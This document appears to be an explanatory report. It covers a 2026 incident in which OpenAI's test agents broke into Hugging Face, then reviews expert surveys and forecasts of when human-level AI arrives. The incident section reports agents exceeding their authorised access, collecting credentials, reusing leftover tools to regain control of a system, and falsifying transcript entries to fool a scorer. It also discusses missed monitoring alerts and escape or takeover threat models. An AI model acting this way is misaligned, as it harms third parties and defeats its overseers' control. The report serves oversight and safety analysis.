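### Was it a bid for power?

The agents were trying to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents were trying to escape human control permanently or had any plan for after the test. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

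Yet the agents gathered far more access than they had any clear use for. In the sample of 100, 66 showed a broader interest in credentials or shared computer systems, and many only vaguely hoped that Hugging Face would contain something useful. The agents didn't need to value power in itself to seek it, which fits Krakovna's argument that a system with almost any goal has a use for more computers.

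Each agent stopped when its run ended, but its notes and tools remained for other agents to use. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain control of an OpenAI system. An AI workforce could therefore pursue a harmful project for a long time even if no single copy had a lasting aim.

This test was very different from office work. OpenAI had told the agents to break into software, given many of them tasks with no solution, and removed protections that its customers' agents have. It later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold.

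The hundredfold reduction is the best evidence for the reassuring reading, but OpenAI measured it itself, and it may not be enough for a very large workforce. Suppose that an AI worker without the protections would act without permission in one task out of 1,000, and that the protections cut this to one in 100,000. Ten million AI workers each doing one task a day would still produce 100 cases a day. Most would probably have no serious consequences, but one could grow into a larger incident, as happened at OpenAI, where the main message board started with one agent asking for help.

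Office work also includes impossible tasks, such as matching an invoice to a purchase order that nobody wrote. A good AI clerk would report that the order is missing, but a very persistent one might search the supplier's private files or forge the order. OpenAI says it is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop when they can't do a task properly.

### How the same facts can reassure or alarm

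People who find the incident reassuring can point to signs of restraint. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but another vetoed the idea as manipulation. An agent that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines declined to on ethical grounds, though it continued the rest of the attack. The agents also made little effort to hide from people. They falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, but the cases the investigators found were small experiments to prepare for fooling the scorer. The agents seemed not to care about disguising their written reasoning, so anyone reading it at the time could have seen what they were doing.

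A more worried interpretation is that people can't count on this openness, because an agent that deceives an automatic scorer might use the same method to deceive a manager. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their developer's computers, in persistent networks that people would struggle to contain. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one.

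The investigation can't show which reading is right. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI, and their agreement with the company excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. METR thinks an investigation covering these questions could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The transcripts were also so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out about 5% of the activity. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

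### How long people took to respond

OpenAI's two accounts and Hugging Face's disclosure give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and take it offline |
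| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts another investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models mainly responsible |

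About eight weeks passed between the first warning sign and the day OpenAI understood what its agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several times when the company missed such signs or failed to act on them. Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

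Most of the attack ended without people stopping it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would probably have been enough time to prevent it if someone had stopped the test at once. But staff had seen warning signs in May and June and let the work continue, so an earlier alert wouldn't necessarily have helped. OpenAI's new rules address this more directly by giving staff 30 minutes after the most serious kind of alert arrives to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

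Warning signs therefore prompted little action before the break-in and much more after it. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an agent in training at OpenAI got round its internet restrictions again, and the company announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

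These were expensive decisions in a very competitive industry, and no law required them. They also didn't last long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later in 2026, which could mean that it had solved the problem in a few weeks or that it had decided to accept more risk. Outsiders would need the results of the same internal tests to tell which.

### Would a pause be as easy with customers?

All of these decisions delayed research or a product that customers did not yet have. OpenAI reports that the July incident did not affect the availability of its services. Only a few OpenAI staff used the model behind most of the attack, yet its last version stayed on for nine days after OpenAI had linked its own agents to the break-in.

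Stopping AI workers that run thousands of accounts departments would be much harder. Suppliers would go unpaid, and firms that had dismissed their clerks would have nobody to take over. Because copies of one model share faults, the developer might have to stop all of them at once, and it would lose revenue every hour. The evidence would probably be no clearer than it was on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff let a test continue even though no customer depended on it.

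A developer would have milder options than switching everything off. It could move customers back to an older model, or stop AI workers from making payments but still let them prepare the paperwork. The first option would work only if the older model was safe and still available, and the second only if firms had arranged for people to approve the payments. Regulators could check firms' readiness in advance by having large employers run for a day without their AI workers, much as companies already hold fire drills and test backup generators.

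## Expert surveys and forecasts

How long firms and regulators have to prepare depends on when human-level AI arrives, how quickly employers adopt it, and how soon superhuman AI follows. Superhuman AI could arrive before most employers have taken on any AI workers. Forecasters have offered many dates for human-level AI but have said much less about the speed of adoption or the gap before superhuman AI.

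### When AI researchers expect machines to match people

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) define the two milestones used in the questions. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labor" is reached when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

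| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of machines doing all tasks | Even chance of machines doing all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the last survey only in September 2026, but the answers predate all the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. The figures here come from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of the researchers contacted replied, and the sample probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used for recruitment.

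In 2023, respondents put the date when machines could do every occupation 69 years after the date when they could do every task. In the latest survey, the gap was 56 years. Grace and colleagues don't know why there is a gap, since an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The order of the questions may be part of the reason. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and then think of a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about the hardest case first may well lead people to choose a later date.

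The last few tasks may also take a long time. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected an even chance that AI could do 90% of human tasks within 25 years and 99% of them within 50. If researchers overlook a few hard tasks when they think about "every task", but remember them when they think about particular jobs, they will give later dates for the jobs.

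The gap is not an estimate of how long deployment would take. AI Impacts told respondents in both questions to "think feasibility, not adoption".

How a survey asks for a date makes a large difference to the answer. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of its respondents in which year machines would have a 50% chance of doing all tasks, and their answers put that year 17 years away. It asked the other half how likely machines were to do all tasks by certain years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

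*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined the answers about tasks and occupations. In this analysis, the median expert in 2023 gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Respondents disagreed widely, which a single median year hardly shows. A quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

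Both AI Impacts questions also include physical work, such as surgery and wiring a house. Human-level AI needs to do only the work that people do through a computer, so the researchers surveyed might well expect it before 2042.

### Forecasts for office work

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, as well as superforecasters, who are generalists with unusual skill at prediction. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about AI that does non-physical work. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person.

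The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. As a rough calculation, multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% conditional chance of agreement by 2050 suggests an overall chance of about 40% by that year.

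The definition is a poor guide to when firms would replace their staff. An employer could dismiss its accounts clerks long before AI outperformed top lawyers and economists. But few accounts departments would want a system that met the definition if it cost five times a clerk's wage.

The question also asks experts to predict what other experts will say. In an earlier survey by the institute, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. The institute first reported this figure as the probability of that scenario and later corrected it, according to the updated post *Introducing LEAP*. The two are different because an expert could be certain that progress will be slower and still expect 23% of colleagues to disagree.

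Forecasts are much earlier when the definition of human-level AI is easier to meet. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said that such AI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. But 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small, and its definition doesn't require AI to do every office job or to be affordable.

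Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast for general AI on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In July 2026 the site listed October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. If the 2025 and 2026 figures refer to the same question, the forecast did not move earlier despite a year of rapid progress on benchmarks.

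### How long would deployment take?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, has made one of the few explicit forecasts of deployment. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives an even chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Once it can, he gives a 25% chance that it will take less than three years before AI is actually doing half of those jobs, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten.

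Alexander starts from the personal computer, which he estimates took about 20 years from becoming invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He halves this because AI has so far spread faster. Adding his two medians puts AI in half of knowledge jobs around 2044. The forecast is one person's judgement, but it does separate what AI can do from what employers use it for.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has considered adoption, but mostly of AI that assists people. Portfolio reports that experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. An hour in which a clerk asks a chatbot to improve an e-mail could count towards the 18%, so the forecast doesn't show how many clerks would lose their jobs.

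The panel's experts also gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity as a "technology of the century", and another 35% chance that it would rank higher, with agriculture or even the rise of humans. Yet their other answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, compared with this combined 70%. Many of them must expect AI to transform society while it still falls short of the best professionals in some office jobs.

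### How soon would superhuman AI follow?

AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 what would happen after machines could do every task. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The median chance of a dramatic increase in the pace of technological progress worldwide was 20% within two years and 80% within 30 years.

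Another group of respondents read the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does nearly all research makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. This is hard to reconcile with the 20% figure for two years unless many respondents expected most of the acceleration to come after the second year.

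The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot survey on a milder acceleration, in which AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that this would happen in the next few years, and superforecasters gave 8%. But the survey, which METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, included only eight experts and ten superforecasters, so replacing one or two participants could have noticeably changed either median.

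For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers. Most agreed on how AI would progress until it could develop AI on its own, but disagreed about what would come next. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for themselves.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

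In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development in 2027. It tracks the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This comes before human-level AI because it concerns only one kind of work.

The project's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. The Japanese editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports that the December 2025 version of the project's model put the automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, then moved his personal forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

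Part of the instability came from the model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the assumption about whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their engineers.

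The method based on engineers' speed starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that in August 2026 AI makes engineers work twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their normal speed. He thinks this gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make engineers 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If engineers were only 1.2 times as fast in August 2026, it would take 33 months and arrive in spring 2029.

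All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same three people chose the assumptions for every method. They acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The August update also added the time needed to train each new system to the model, which makes very fast progress from the automated coder to superhuman AI less likely. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland still expect progress to be faster than the model's estimate, in Lifland's case mainly because AI could also automate chip research and production. Even a three-year gap between the two would be much shorter than most of AI Impacts' respondents expected, especially since the project starts counting from a weaker system than the survey did.

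Since August, the project has assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It had not made clear whether its earlier forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. If governments limit AI development or companies pause it for a long time, the newer dates could be too early, but that would not show that the project had misjudged the technology.

After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, some forecasters shortened their timelines even further. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the AI Futures Project subtitled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed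 what the companies had already said. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

### How likely do researchers think a catastrophe is?

In the AI Impacts survey published in 2026, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5% in 2023. The question covers AI of any ability at any time, so the answers don't show how much of the danger researchers attribute to human-level AI workers.

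Estimates are lower for narrower questions. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the median probability given for AI causing human extinction before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Those figures exclude futures in which people survive but lose control.

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median researcher gave less than an even chance to only one trait, taking actions to attain power. The researchers answered almost three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and collected far more access than they needed.

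### How good have the forecasts been?

Panels have badly underestimated progress on some tests. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts in the field gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that standard in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In spring 2026, the institute's experts predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

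Researchers have also sometimes been too optimistic. In both 2016 and 2023, AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to do 18 specific tasks, and the 2023 respondents gave later dates for 15 of them.

*AI 2027* was more accurate about technical progress than about how people would respond. In August 2026 its authors estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace in the scenario. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort, but as far as they knew, this had not happened. Their biggest error was predicting that AI would become much more prominent in public opinion than a survey showed.

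That pattern is a reason for caution about forecasts of deployment, which also depends on how people respond. A panel that underestimates mathematics scores may still be right that firms will take decades to reorganise. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, expects "enormous inertia" in the real world to delay complete social change, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). *AI 2027* was early by some months, but that error is little guide to whether employers would need two years or twenty to adopt a system that could do the job.

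The firms in the Census Bureau's survey predicted their own use of AI well, but only six months ahead and for products they could already buy. Forecasters could build a longer record by predicting each year what share of working hours AI will assist with and what share it will do without a person. If they keep underestimating the second share, their dates for wide deployment are probably too late.
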